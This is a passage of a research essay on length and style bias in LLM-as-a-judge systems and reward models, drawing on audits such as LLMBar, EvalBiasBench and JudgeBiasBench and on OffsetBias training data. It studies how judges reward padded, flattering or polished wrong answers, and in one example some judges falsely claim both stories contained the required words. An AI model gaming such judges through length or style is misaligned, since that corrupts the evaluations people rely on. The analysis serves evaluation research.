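Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer answers. All five models chose a complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so an inability to recognize completeness doesn't explain the low scores of GPT-4o and Claude. Fifty pairs are too few to support Soumik's description of Claude as preferring concise answers. The margin of error on a score near zero can be as wide as ±0.28, so Claude's −0.12 could easily be chance.

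The prompt also affects the preference for length. When Soumik told the models to reason step by step and score each answer on five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude from −0.12 to +0.14. (In this version, the models also judged each pair in both orders, and differing verdicts counted as a tie.) So a model that looks neutral under a bare prompt may favor longer answers under the more detailed instructions a developer would probably use for labeling.

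Markdown had a larger effect than padding on every model except Llama. The preference for markdown was strongest for technical questions. In mathematics, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version every time. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to follow, so Soumik checked the result against human readers on 30 of the pairs. The readers chose markdown 57% of the time, while every model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

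The human figure is uncertain because it comes from two readers, one of them Soumik, who agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Still, 57% of 60 verdicts would be an unlikely result if the true human rate were near the models' roughly 90%. Claude's results also show that a labeler can be indifferent to padding and still have a strong style bias, so finding no preference for padding does not rule out a style bias.

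### Why do the correlations show almost no bias?

Norman and colleagues tested 21 prompted judges, including models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts. None had a correlation above 0.011. They conclude that judges have become much less sensitive to length since 2023, and recommend that people validating judges stop treating length as a leading concern under standard pairwise instructions. But Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly favored padded answers in Soumik's test, had correlations of just 0.0011 and 0.0025 in this one.

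The two tests measure different things. Little except length can decide the verdict in a padded pair, but in an ordinary pair one answer is often plainly better, and even a judge that prefers padding may pick it. Suppose quality decides 90 of 100 ordinary pairs and is unrelated to length, and the other 10 are close enough for length to matter. A judge with Llama's padding score would pick the longer answer in about 7 of those 10 pairs and about 52 of all 100, which gives a correlation of roughly 0.04.

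With 2,391 pairs, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.04 in either direction, so the audit could miss a bias of this kind. For the same reason, the last column of the table can't be used to rank the models, although it puts Claude highest and Llama near the bottom.

This explanation works only if longer answers on MT-Bench are no better than shorter ones. If they are often better, a correlation near zero is strange. Suppose the longer answer is better in 65 of 100 pairs, and a judge is right on 83 of the 100, about the rate at which these judges agreed with the human verdicts when people had picked a winner. To show no preference for length, the judge must pick the longer answer about 50 times, which means 16 of its 17 mistakes must favor the shorter answer. Such a judge would be strongly biased toward short answers, even though the correlation would be near zero.

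21 models from nine providers are unlikely to all have a brevity bias of just the right size, particularly since some of them favor padding. Perhaps length and quality are unrelated on MT-Bench, though that would be unusual given how voters behave elsewhere. Or a few pairs of answers with very different lengths may dominate the calculation and hide a pattern in the other pairs.

The result could also come from how the data were coded. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer both times, choosing "A" when it comes first and "B" when it comes second. If the analysis reverses the sign of the length difference when the answers swap places, both verdicts count as preferences for the longer answer. If it keeps the original sign, the verdicts cancel out, and any judge that ignores position will score close to zero for length preference, however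 strong that preference is. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let others check the coding.

The figures also don't establish a decline since 2023. Norman and colleagues compare them with *Style Over Substance* (2025), which first appeared in 2023 and found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. That test differs from measuring a correlation across ordinary pairs. A judge could prefer the answers with errors and still show a correlation near zero across ordinary pairs.

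## How does a preference for length get from the labels into the judge?

A judge can acquire a preference for length in at least three ways. The labeler may reward length, and the judge learns to do the same. Even if the labeler is fair, longer answers in the training data may usually be better, so length helps the judge predict the winner. Or the base model may have favored long, fluent text before it was trained to judge. A fairer labeler helps only in the first case.

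### A labeler who rewards length

Suppose a labeler cares about quality but also likes long answers, so that the gap between answers A and B in the Bradley-Terry formula is Δq + γ·Δℓ. Here Δq is how much better A is than B, Δℓ is how much longer it is, and γ is the weight the labeler gives to length. A scalar reward model fits these labels best when it scores an answer of quality q and length ℓ as q + γℓ, so it reproduces the labeler's weight on length. Nothing in the labels marks the length term as a mistake. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data alone may not distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one, however many comparisons one collects.

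A labeler's mild preference for length can also become absolute in the judge. With γ = 0.25, the labeler picks the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time when their lengths differ by one unit. The judge scores the longer answer 0.25 higher, so if it always picks the answer with the higher score, it picks the longer one every time.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes length bias in judges to the preference labels they are trained on. Its evidence is that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 common preference datasets, and that ten reward models all scored detailed versions of GPT-4's answers highest and concise versions lowest. But both findings would also be expected if the longer answers were better.

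*Under the Surface* (2024) gives more direct evidence that judges learn the particular preferences of their labelers. Researchers trained RoBERTa, a small older language model, on either human or machine preferences. On two datasets, the models trained on machine preferences were about 10% less accurate at predicting human choices than those trained on human preferences. The experiment didn't measure how much of the gap came from length.

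### Length as a clue to quality

A judge can learn to favor length even from a labeler who ignores it. The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements.

For each pair of answers, let Q be the difference in quality and L the difference in length, both scaled to have variance 1, with correlation ρ. The labels depend only on Q. The judge reads quality imperfectly, so it has only X = Q + noise, where the noise has variance v and is unrelated to Q or L. Its best linear estimate of Q has the form aX + bL. The best weights leave an error that is uncorrelated with both X and L, which gives two equations:

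a(1 + v) + bρ = 1

aρ + b = ρ

Solving them gives the weight on length:

b = ρv / (1 + v − ρ²)

| Correlation of quality and length (ρ) | Noise variance (v) | Weight on the judge's reading (a) | Weight on length (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.29 |

Fair labels are therefore not enough to prevent the bias. If the correlation is 0.5 and the noise is normally distributed with variance 1, an answer that is one unit longer but no better wins about 75% of the time. Relying on length makes the judge more accurate on pairs like the ones it learned from, but leads it to make mistakes on padded answers, where extra length no longer indicates quality.

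A judge that measures quality more accurately relies less on length. Cutting the noise variance to 0.25 reduces the padded answer's win rate to about 63%, and a judge that measured quality perfectly would give length no weight.

The last row shows that developers can overcorrect the data. If they add so many counter-examples that longer answers in the data are usually worse, the judge learns to penalize length and may choose an incomplete answer over a complete one.

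The effect of length on a real judge need not be linear. Park and colleagues found that length began to hurt their judge's accuracy on LLMBar only when the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one.

### Do trained judges rely on length more than their labels do?

In the example, quality has a correlation of 0.5 with length. The judge's estimate of quality correlates with length more strongly, at 0.66 for the noisier judge and 0.55 for the better one. An imperfect judge should therefore exaggerate the pattern in its training labels, but less so as it improves.

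In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They counted the answer with more net votes as the better one. The models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the votes did, though the models' correlation tended to fall with more training data and larger models.

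Early in training, a model chose the answer voters preferred in 82% of pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 57% where it was shorter. As training continued, the first figure stayed roughly level and the second slowly rose. StackExchange voters may like length for its own sake, so the labels may be biased. But that wouldn't explain why the models relied on length more than the voters did, or why they relied on it less as they improved.

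A judge that can't detect quality at all matches the most labels by always picking the longer answer, even if longer answers win only 56% of the time. Some early reward models came close to this. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models based on Llama-7B on three datasets and measured how strongly the models' scores correlated with length across eight answers to the same prompt. They then discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference, and retrained the models.

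| Training set | Source of the labels | Longer answer wins | Correlation of score with length | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | StackExchange votes | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | Prompts asking a model for good or bad replies | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The WebGPT model predicted the labels 61.5% of the time, only about six percentage points better than always choosing the longer answer. Across the datasets, the models had low confidence on most training pairs, and their high-confidence errors nearly always favored the longer answer.

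Balancing the data by length tests whether the imbalance causes the correlation. On WebGPT and Stack, balancing nearly eliminated the correlation, so the imbalance had produced most of it. Balancing also lowered accuracy, from 70% to 61.9% on Stack and to a near-random 52.6% on WebGPT. Some loss is expected because balancing removes a useful clue, and the balanced sets were also smaller. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, so something else must have sustained it, perhaps the base model or another feature that tends to accompany length.

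RLCD's labels came from the prompts used to write the replies, so no labeler compared the finished texts. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied another method of this kind, in which a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt and the larger model's answer is always labeled better. The preferred answer was longer in about 82% of pairs from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 87% of pairs from Google's Gemma 2 models. In two sets of pairs from the OLMo 2 family, it was longer in only 48% and 44%.

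Curci and colleagues derive how well a single feature, such as exceeding 300 words, predicts the label in data like this:

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 · |p_large − p_small|

Here p_large and p_small are the shares of each model's answers that have the feature. If the larger model exceeds 300 words in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, word count alone predicts the label 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken this clue, but drawing answers from many models can, unless stronger models generally write more. Curci and colleagues used their pairs to train chat models without a judge, but a judge trained on the same pairs could use the same clue.

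The exaggeration extends beyond length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited answers to increase one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Averaged over the five, the presence of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with reward-model choices. The models' training data favored some of these features. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The averages don't show the size of the effect for length alone, and part of the gap between human and reward-model choices could come from the base models.

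### One set of labels, three kinds of judge

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested how much a judge's architecture matters once the training data is fixed. Using the data behind JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, they trained three kinds of judge on each set:

- A generation judge, based on Vicuna-7B, that writes its verdict as text.
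- A classification judge, also based on Vicuna-7B, whose text-producing layer they replaced with one that outputs only a verdict or score.
- A classification judge based on DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that is built to analyze text and not to write it.

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeLM's test | Accuracy on PandaLM's test | Correlation on Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, generation | 82.4% | 72.4% | 0.826 |
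| Vicuna, classification | 82.2% | 70.9% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, classification | 81.3% | 72.3% | 0.835 |

The exception was Auto-J's test, where DeBERTa did much worse, possibly because many of the items exceeded its limit of 512 tokens.

The three judges also tended to give the same verdicts. On JudgeLM's test, they agreed with one another at an F1 of 83 to 85, where 100 is perfect, but with GPT-4 at only about 65. Their F1 scores against the test labels were 68 to 72, so they agreed with one another more than with the labeler they were trained to imitate. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a general model into a narrow classifier fitted to its training data.

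The judges could agree closely without having learned a shortcut. If GPT-4's labels contain random mistakes, three good judges will all disagree with them on the same pairs. But another result supports describing the judges as narrow classifiers. Huang and colleagues tested Auto-J and Prometheus with prompts written for specific tasks, such as checking for factual errors, and in most cases the judges did no better than with their usual prompts. A judge that responds so little to its instructions may also fail to disregard length when told to.

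Vicuna and DeBERTa had very different pre-training, but they gave mostly the same verdicts after training on the same labels. The labels therefore seem to matter much more than the base model when the answers are like those in the training data.

### Does the base model bring its own preference?

The base model can influence a judge's decisions more when the answers are less familiar. Huang and colleagues suggest that language-model training itself creates a preference for verbosity, since a model trained to write fluent, verbose text may also favor such text when judging. As evidence, they note that the DeBERTa judge beat the released judges on every adversarial set in LLMBar.

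The DeBERTa judge still did badly, scoring between 27% and 55% on the four LLMBar sets, where guessing would give 50%. It had never been trained to write but still usually preferred the polished wrong answer, so training as a writer can't be the whole explanation. DeBERTa's advantage could also come from its different architecture, and LLMBar doesn't isolate the effect of length.

If learning to write text were enough to create the bias, all general models used as judges would favor padding. In Soumik's test, only some of them did. Later tuning may have removed the preference from some models or added it to others, so the test doesn't show what pre-training alone does.

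There is good evidence that reward models can inherit preferences other than length from their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data. They used these models to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom relatively higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships relatively higher. The base models differed in the same way before reward training.

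With 77,000 training pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and in a further test with Qwen-based models, a gap remained even with 100,000 pairs. JudgeLM's training set had 100,000 examples, so a judge trained on that many could plausibly keep some of its base model's preferences.

One-token answers can't reveal a preference for length, but they do hint at one for style. The token that Gemma favored most strongly compared with Llama was a markdown marker for bold text. Christian and colleagues found this in the chat models but didn't test whether the reward models inherited it.

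*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), by contrast, concludes that most of the bias it studied comes from reward training. It examined how adding a short prefix to the text can shift a reward model's choices. Each base model had its own pattern of preferences before training, but the patterns became similar afterwards. This study didn't measure length either.

Park and colleagues designed their OffsetBias data on the assumption that judges get their biases from pre-training and instruction tuning. One of their comparisons fits this view. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 44.8% on LLMBar's four adversarial sets before training as a judge, and 63.7% after training on 268,000 ordinary preference examples, without the OffsetBias data. The model was already easy to mislead before judge training, and ordinary training made it less so, even though the preferred answers in such data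 are usually longer. Training may have improved its ability to judge quality more than it strengthened any preference for length.

### Do copied reasons pass on the teacher's taste?

Many trained judges learn to reproduce a teacher's written reasons as well as its verdicts. If GPT-4 often explains a choice by calling the answer "more detailed", a judge trained to copy the explanation is explicitly taught to favor detail. Prometheus writes its feedback before the score, so a remark praising detail can directly influence the score. PandaLM and JudgeLM give the verdict first, so their reasons can affect it only through what the model learned in training.

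Reasons could also reduce the bias, because an explanation can identify the factual error that made a long answer lose, and a bare verdict can't. PandaLM improved when trained on reasons and reference answers, but that result doesn't show which of the two helped, or whether either reduced the bias.

A judge can learn a preference for length from labels that include no reasons. Huang and colleagues' classification judges learned only from verdicts or scores, yet they mostly agreed with the generation judge. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges fine-tuned on a teacher's output come to favor the teacher's own answers, whatever their quality. If the teacher writes at length, as GPT-4 tends to, this bias would often favor the longer answer too. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train one judge on verdicts alone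 and another on the same verdicts with reasons, then compare them on pairs where one answer is padded.

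## Are the released judges more biased towards length than ordinary models prompted to judge?

Long or polished answers mislead the trained judges of 2023 and 2024 far more often than they mislead the best general models. But these judges are not clearly worse than general models from the same period, and some newer trained judges resist padding about as well as any prompted model tested. Most of the evidence comes from three audits, which used LLMBar, EvalBiasBench and JudgeBiasBench.

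### Four trained judges on LLMBar

Huang and colleagues ran the released versions of JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and the first Prometheus on LLMBar, which consists of pairs of answers where only one follows the instruction. The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right. The GPT-3.5 column comes from a separate run by Park and colleagues.

| Set of pairs | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | GPT-3.5 (prompted) | GPT-4 (prompted) |
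|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 80.5 | 93.5 |
| Wrong answer fits a similar instruction | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 64.2 |
| Wrong answer fits an instruction altered by GPT-4 | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 28.8 | 76.6 |
| Wrong answer written by GPT-4 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 40.4 | 76.6 |
| Handwritten pairs | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 75.0 |

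On the four adversarial sets, the trained judges scored between 17% and 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trained judges are "severely biased toward superficial quality" and neglect whether an answer follows the instruction.

Scores this far below 50% suggest a bias and not just weak judgment. A judge that couldn't tell which answer was better, and didn't favour polish, would be right about half the time. This holds even though Zeng and colleagues kept pairs that had misled ChatGPT, because a judge whose mistakes were unrelated to ChatGPT's would still score about 50% on them. The trained judges evidently prefer the same wrong answers as ChatGPT.

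However, a model can show that attraction without being trained as a judge. GPT-3.5 averaged 31.0% over the four adversarial sets, almost the same as JudgeLM's 31.1% and slightly above the other three. The comparison puts GPT-3.5 at a disadvantage, since the filter selected ChatGPT's own mistakes. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general model from 2024, also scored below 50%, and Zeng and colleagues found that even the much larger Llama-2-70B-Chat and Falcon-180B-Chat barely beat chance.

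Prometheus's column is the least informative. Its developers trained it to score one answer at a time, but Huang and colleagues asked it to score two at once. On JudgeLM's test questions, its accuracy was 24.6% in that format and 54.2% when it scored each answer separately. Its 53% on the natural pairs suggests that the format lowered its accuracy even without misleading answers. Auto-J's prompt allows a tie, and JudgeLM can give both answers the same score. If ties counted as errors, they would pull a judge below 50% without any bias.

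The result replicates for at least PandaLM and Auto-J. Park and colleagues reran both on LLMBar and got adversarial averages of 23.4% and 27.4%, close to the 26.7% and 28.3% calculated from the table.

The prompt also matters. GPT-4's figures in the table are the same as those Zeng and colleagues published for GPT-4 when they simply asked it to pick the better answer. When they added rules, such as putting faithful execution of the instruction first, its adversarial average rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. The early trained judges are harder to improve this way. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompts of JudgeLM and PandaLM to ask for an explanation before the verdict, both judges kept to the output format they had learned in training.

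Scalar reward models of the same period did no better. Zeng and colleagues tested two from AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit for training chat models, and both usually chose the wrong answer on the adversarial sets. The one trained on labels from language models averaged 31.1% accuracy and the one trained on human labels averaged 38.0%, so human labels may have helped a little.

### The length cases in EvalBiasBench

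LLMBar does not separate length from tone and formatting, but EvalBiasBench includes 34 items that test for length bias. Park and colleagues ran general models, trained generative judges and scalar reward models on those items.

| Judge | Type | Right out of 34 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 31 | 91.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 21 | 61.8% |
| Phi-3-medium | Prompted | 16 | 47.1% |
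| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Prompted | 12 | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prompted | 8 | 23.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted | 7 | 20.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Prompted | 0 | 0.0% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | Trained, generative | 6 | 17.6% |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | Trained, generative | 5 | 14.7% |
| Auto-J-13B | Trained, generative | 4 | 11.8% |
| PandaLM | Trained, generative | 0 | 0.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar reward model | 16 | 47.1% |
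| Eurus-RM-7B | Scalar reward model | 14 | 41.2% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Scalar reward model | 14 | 41.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | Scalar reward model | 4 | 11.8% |

GPT-4o's lead over the trained generative judges is much too large to be chance, but most of the smaller gaps could be. GPT-3.5 beat the smaller Prometheus 2 by a single verdict, and the 34 verdicts carry less information than 34 separate pairs would because every pair appears twice.

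The best comparison in the table is between Llama-2-70B-Chat and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They are the same size and come from the same company, less than a year apart, and neither was specially trained as a judge. The older model got every length case wrong, while the newer one got 62% right. Any comparison between a judge built on a 2023 model and a general model from 2024 also includes this kind of difference between older and newer models.

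Park and colleagues suggest that the scalar reward models did better than the generative judges because reward-model training directly widens the gap between the scores of the good and the bad answer, while generative judges are trained to produce text. This may be part of the reason, but Starling-RM-34B was trained in a similar way to the other reward models and did no better than Auto-J, despite being the largest of the four.

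### What the judges said about the sailors

The judges' written reasons for the sailors-and-boat story give some idea of what goes wrong. In that pair, only the short story includes both required words.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct all chose the long story, so this pair defeated even the model that did best on the set. PandaLM, Auto-J and the larger Prometheus 2 chose it too, and gave reasons:

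- PandaLM praised the long story's plot, with its "clear conflict and resolution", and called the short one more general. It didn't mention the required words.
- Auto-J called the long story more engaging and detailed, and said that it "effectively uses the given words".
- Prometheus 2 said that both stories include the two words, then preferred the long one as more detailed and engaging. It described the short story as "much simpler and less detailed".

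All three reasons favor the richer story, which looks like verbosity bias. But Auto-J and Prometheus 2 also wrongly claimed that both stories included the words. If that had been true, preferring the more eventful story would have been reasonable, although the request was for a *quick* story. So their verdicts could come from a failure to check the text. They could also have preferred the long story first and made the false claim because of that preference. Auto-J gave the quoted reason only after its verdict. Prometheus 2 gave its reason first, but that doesn't prove the reason caused the verdict.

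PandaLM's reason is more consistent with a bias, because it doesn't mention the one requirement that separates the two stories. But PandaLM writes its verdict before its reason, so the reason may only be a plausible defense of a choice already made.

### Padding the worse answer in JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest of the three audits and the only one that compares each judge's verdicts before and after an edit. The table gives each judge's accuracy on the 291 length pairs before the edit and its length BSR, which is the share of its correct verdicts that became wrong after the edit.

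| Judge | Type | Accuracy before the edit | Length BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Prompted | 84.9% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 86.9% | 22.5% |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 89.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompted | 68.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 72.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| Selene Mini (8B) | Trained, generative | 76.3% | 23.9% |
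| Prometheus 2 (7B) | Trained, generative | 70.5% | 51.2% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Trained, generative | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| Auto-J-13B | Trained, generative | 73.5% | 73.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model | 85.2% | 12.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 84.2% | 15.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar reward model | 80.4% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar reward model | 84.5% | 38.2% |

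Auto-J judged about 214 of the 291 original pairs correctly, and about 158 of those verdicts became wrong. Each BSR has a sampling error of roughly four to eight percentage points either way, so the gap between Auto-J and Selene is real, but Selene and DeepSeek-R1 are too close to rank.

The early trained judges again did worse than Claude. But GPT-3.5, which is about as old, had a higher BSR than JudgeLM or Prometheus 2. Selene was less sensitive to length than both of the prompted models near its own size, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The ranking seems to follow the models' age and strength more closely than whether they were trained to judge.

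Zhou and colleagues filtered the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may also slightly raise the scores of strong general models, since a model that judges much like Gemini will tend to get the remaining pairs right.

JudgeLM's BSR of 59.1% needs particular care because many of the model's roughly 154 correct verdicts may have been lucky. It was right on only 53.0% of the pairs before padding, barely better than guessing, and random guessing alone gives a BSR of 50%.

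Over all twelve biases in the test, 763 of JudgeLM's 2,406 correct verdicts turned wrong (32%), while 279 of its 2,098 wrong verdicts turned right (13%). Random guessing would put both rates near 50%, so JudgeLM wasn't guessing at random each time. Its verdicts were fairly stable, and when they changed, they usually moved towards the answer that the edit favored. JudgeLM seems to have a bias, but these counts don't show how much of it concerns length. The imbalance was greater for Auto-J, with 1,149 verdicts turning wrong and 201 turning right.

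### Comparing judges with their own base models

A fairer test compares a trained judge with its base model. PandaLM is a fine-tuned version of the first LLaMA, JudgeLM of Vicuna and Auto-J of Llama 2, all released in 2023. GPT-4o is much more capable than Llama 2, so its 79-point lead over Auto-J on the length cases reflects that difference as well as any effect of judge training.

The audits include a few pairs of a released judge and a prompted model that share a base model, or appear to from their names. *Atla Selene Mini* reports that Selene was fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Selene's developers and Zhou and colleagues also tested as a prompted judge.

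| Base model | Measure | Prompted base model | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Length cases right in EvalBiasBench | 35.3% | 14.7% (Prometheus 2) |
| Llama 3 8B | Length cases right in EvalBiasBench | 23.5% | 41.2% (FsfairX) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All cases right in EvalBiasBench | 65.0% | 86.3% (Selene) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BSR over twelve biases (lower is better) | 31.6% | 23.9% (Selene) |
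| Qwen3-8B | Length BSR (lower is better) | 41.2% | 12.5% (Skywork-Reward-V2) |

Only Prometheus 2 did worse than its base model. The difference is seven verdicts out of 34, which could be chance given that each pair counts twice. Over all six categories of EvalBiasBench, Prometheus 2 and Mixtral both scored about 34%. FsfairX's advantage over Llama 3 8B on the length cases is just as uncertain.

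The gap between Qwen3-8B and its Skywork counterpart is much better supported, and it concerns only length. However, it reflects a change in output format as well as training, since the Skywork model outputs a score while Qwen3-8B writes a verdict. The Skywork model was also more accurate on the unedited pairs, at 85.2% against 72.5%, so training improved its judgment as well as its resistance to padding.

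Selene's lower BSR is weaker evidence of lower bias than it seems. Over the twelve biases, the edits cut Selene's accuracy from 75.2% to 60.8% and the prompted Llama's from 71.2% to 56.9%, falls of 14.4 and 14.3 points. The edits turned correct verdicts wrong on about 18% of all pairs for Selene and 22% for Llama, but they also turned wrong verdicts correct on about 4% and 8%. Random inconsistency would move roughly as many verdicts one way as the other, so the net fall in accuracy is a better guide to bias than BSR. By that measure, Selene is about as biased as the prompted Llama, although training made it more accurate and more consistent.

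On EvalBiasBench, by contrast, Selene beat its base model by 21 points. The two results are compatible if training mainly helped Selene notice errors. Every wrong answer in EvalBiasBench has an objective fault, and a judge that finds it can choose correctly however attractive the answer is. Neither result isolates the effect of length. The scores also depend on the set-up. GPT-4o scored 76.3% on EvalBiasBench in the Selene developers' run and 86.9% in Park and colleagues' run.

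### Can greater ability explain the rest?

If trained judges are better or worse than prompted ones at judging in general, the difference should appear in tests where length gives no clue to the correct answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) comes close to such a test. Each of its 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, and the correct answers average 562 tokens against 561 for the incorrect ones. Answers within a pair can still differ in length, so a length bias will lead a judge to the right answer in some pairs and the wrong one in others, but always choosing the longer answer should help little overall.

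Zhou and colleagues tested several judges on hard questions and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. Guessing independently in each order would score 25%. Selene scored 24.9%, below the 30.3% of its own base model, and Qwen3-8B scored 45.4%. Yet Selene's length BSR was far lower than Qwen3-8B's, so it resisted padding better. Ability on hard questions and resistance to padding are therefore partly separate.

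Another way to separate bias from merit is to compare judges with people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in seven languages, measures how much more often a judge prefers the longer answer than people do on the same comparisons. If people chose the longer answer 60% of the time and a judge chose it 70%, the judge's length bias would be 10 percentage points. Preferring longer answers because they are better doesn't count as bias on this measure, as long as the people have no length bias themselves.

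### Does fine-tuning teach judges to rely on appearances?

Zhou and colleagues report that general-purpose models are more robust than fine-tuned generative judges, and suggest that current fine-tuning practices inadvertently encourage judges to rely on superficial features. They also credit the general models' greater size and knowledge, which are hard to separate from the effect of fine-tuning in this comparison. The prompted group includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, while the four fine-tuned judges have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and three of them are built on models from 2023.

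Their explanation is more convincing for style than for length. Added formatting overturned 47.9% of Selene's correct verdicts, and a more confident tone overturned 43.8%. The figures were 42.2% and 23.3% for prompted Qwen2.5-7B, and 22.4% and 17.7% for Qwen3-8B. Selene was thus less affected by padding than either of these models but more affected by formatting and tone. Without the same two figures for Llama 3.1 8B, we can't tell whether Selene acquired this weakness in judge training or already had it.

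The scalar reward models fit this account less well, because they too are fine-tuned judges. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models have only 8 billion parameters, but their length BSRs were 12.5% and 15.5%, close to Claude's 11.2% and Kimi's 13.0%. Formatting affected them more than length did, overturning 20% to 22% of their correct verdicts, but it had the same effect on Claude. Zhou and colleagues attribute the Skywork models' robustness to larger and better-curated preference data.

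Other reward models from the Llama 3.1 8B family support that view. On the original length pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 was right 84.5% of the time and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B 84.2%, so an ordinary accuracy test would show almost no difference between them. After the padding, RM-RB2 lost 38.2% of its correct verdicts and Skywork lost 15.5%. The two could differ in training method as well as data, but they are the same size and produce the same kind of output, so a weaker base model probably doesn't explain the gap.

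## Can different training data remove the bias?

Holding the base model fixed and changing the training data is a cleaner test than comparing released models. Three groups have run such experiments, and in each one the judge trained on the new data had a weaker preference for longer answers or for superficial features in general. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the special data, and whether some of the corrected judges are now biased against longer answers.

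### How OffsetBias makes attractive wrong answers

Park and colleagues built OffsetBias, a set of counter-examples in which the worse of two answers has the more attractive style. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but it had difficulty writing ones that were hard enough to reject. Asking for particular errors worked better, and they relied on GPT-4's usual style to make those wrong answers attractive.

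They used two methods. The off-topic method builds pairs the same way as one part of LLMBar. GPT-4 turns an instruction into a similar but different one and answers it, and that answer serves as the wrong answer to the original instruction. The right answer comes from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset. In one pair, the instruction asks for ten things people can do to conserve energy. The right answer is ten short lines, while the wrong answer explains ten ways to save water and is several times as long.

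In the erroneous-response method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes a flawed answer to the original instruction. The answer may contain a false fact, cover only part of the request, add irrelevant material, omit something essential or go off topic. For the metaphor "He was a beacon of hope", the right answer is one sentence about encouragement and optimism, and the wrong one is a paragraph about lighthouses. GPT-4 then checks that the flawed answers are actually wrong.

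Finally, Park and colleagues removed the easy pairs. They ran two judges on every pair, GPT-3.5 and a Llama judge trained on ordinary preference data, and discarded the pairs that both got right. This difficulty filter and the earlier quality checks removed about 60% of the material and left 8,504 pairs, of which 3,062 are off-topic and 5,442 erroneous. The wrong answer is usually the longer one. It also has a definite fault, so the labels don't depend on anyone's taste for length.

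### Ordinary preference data did most of the work

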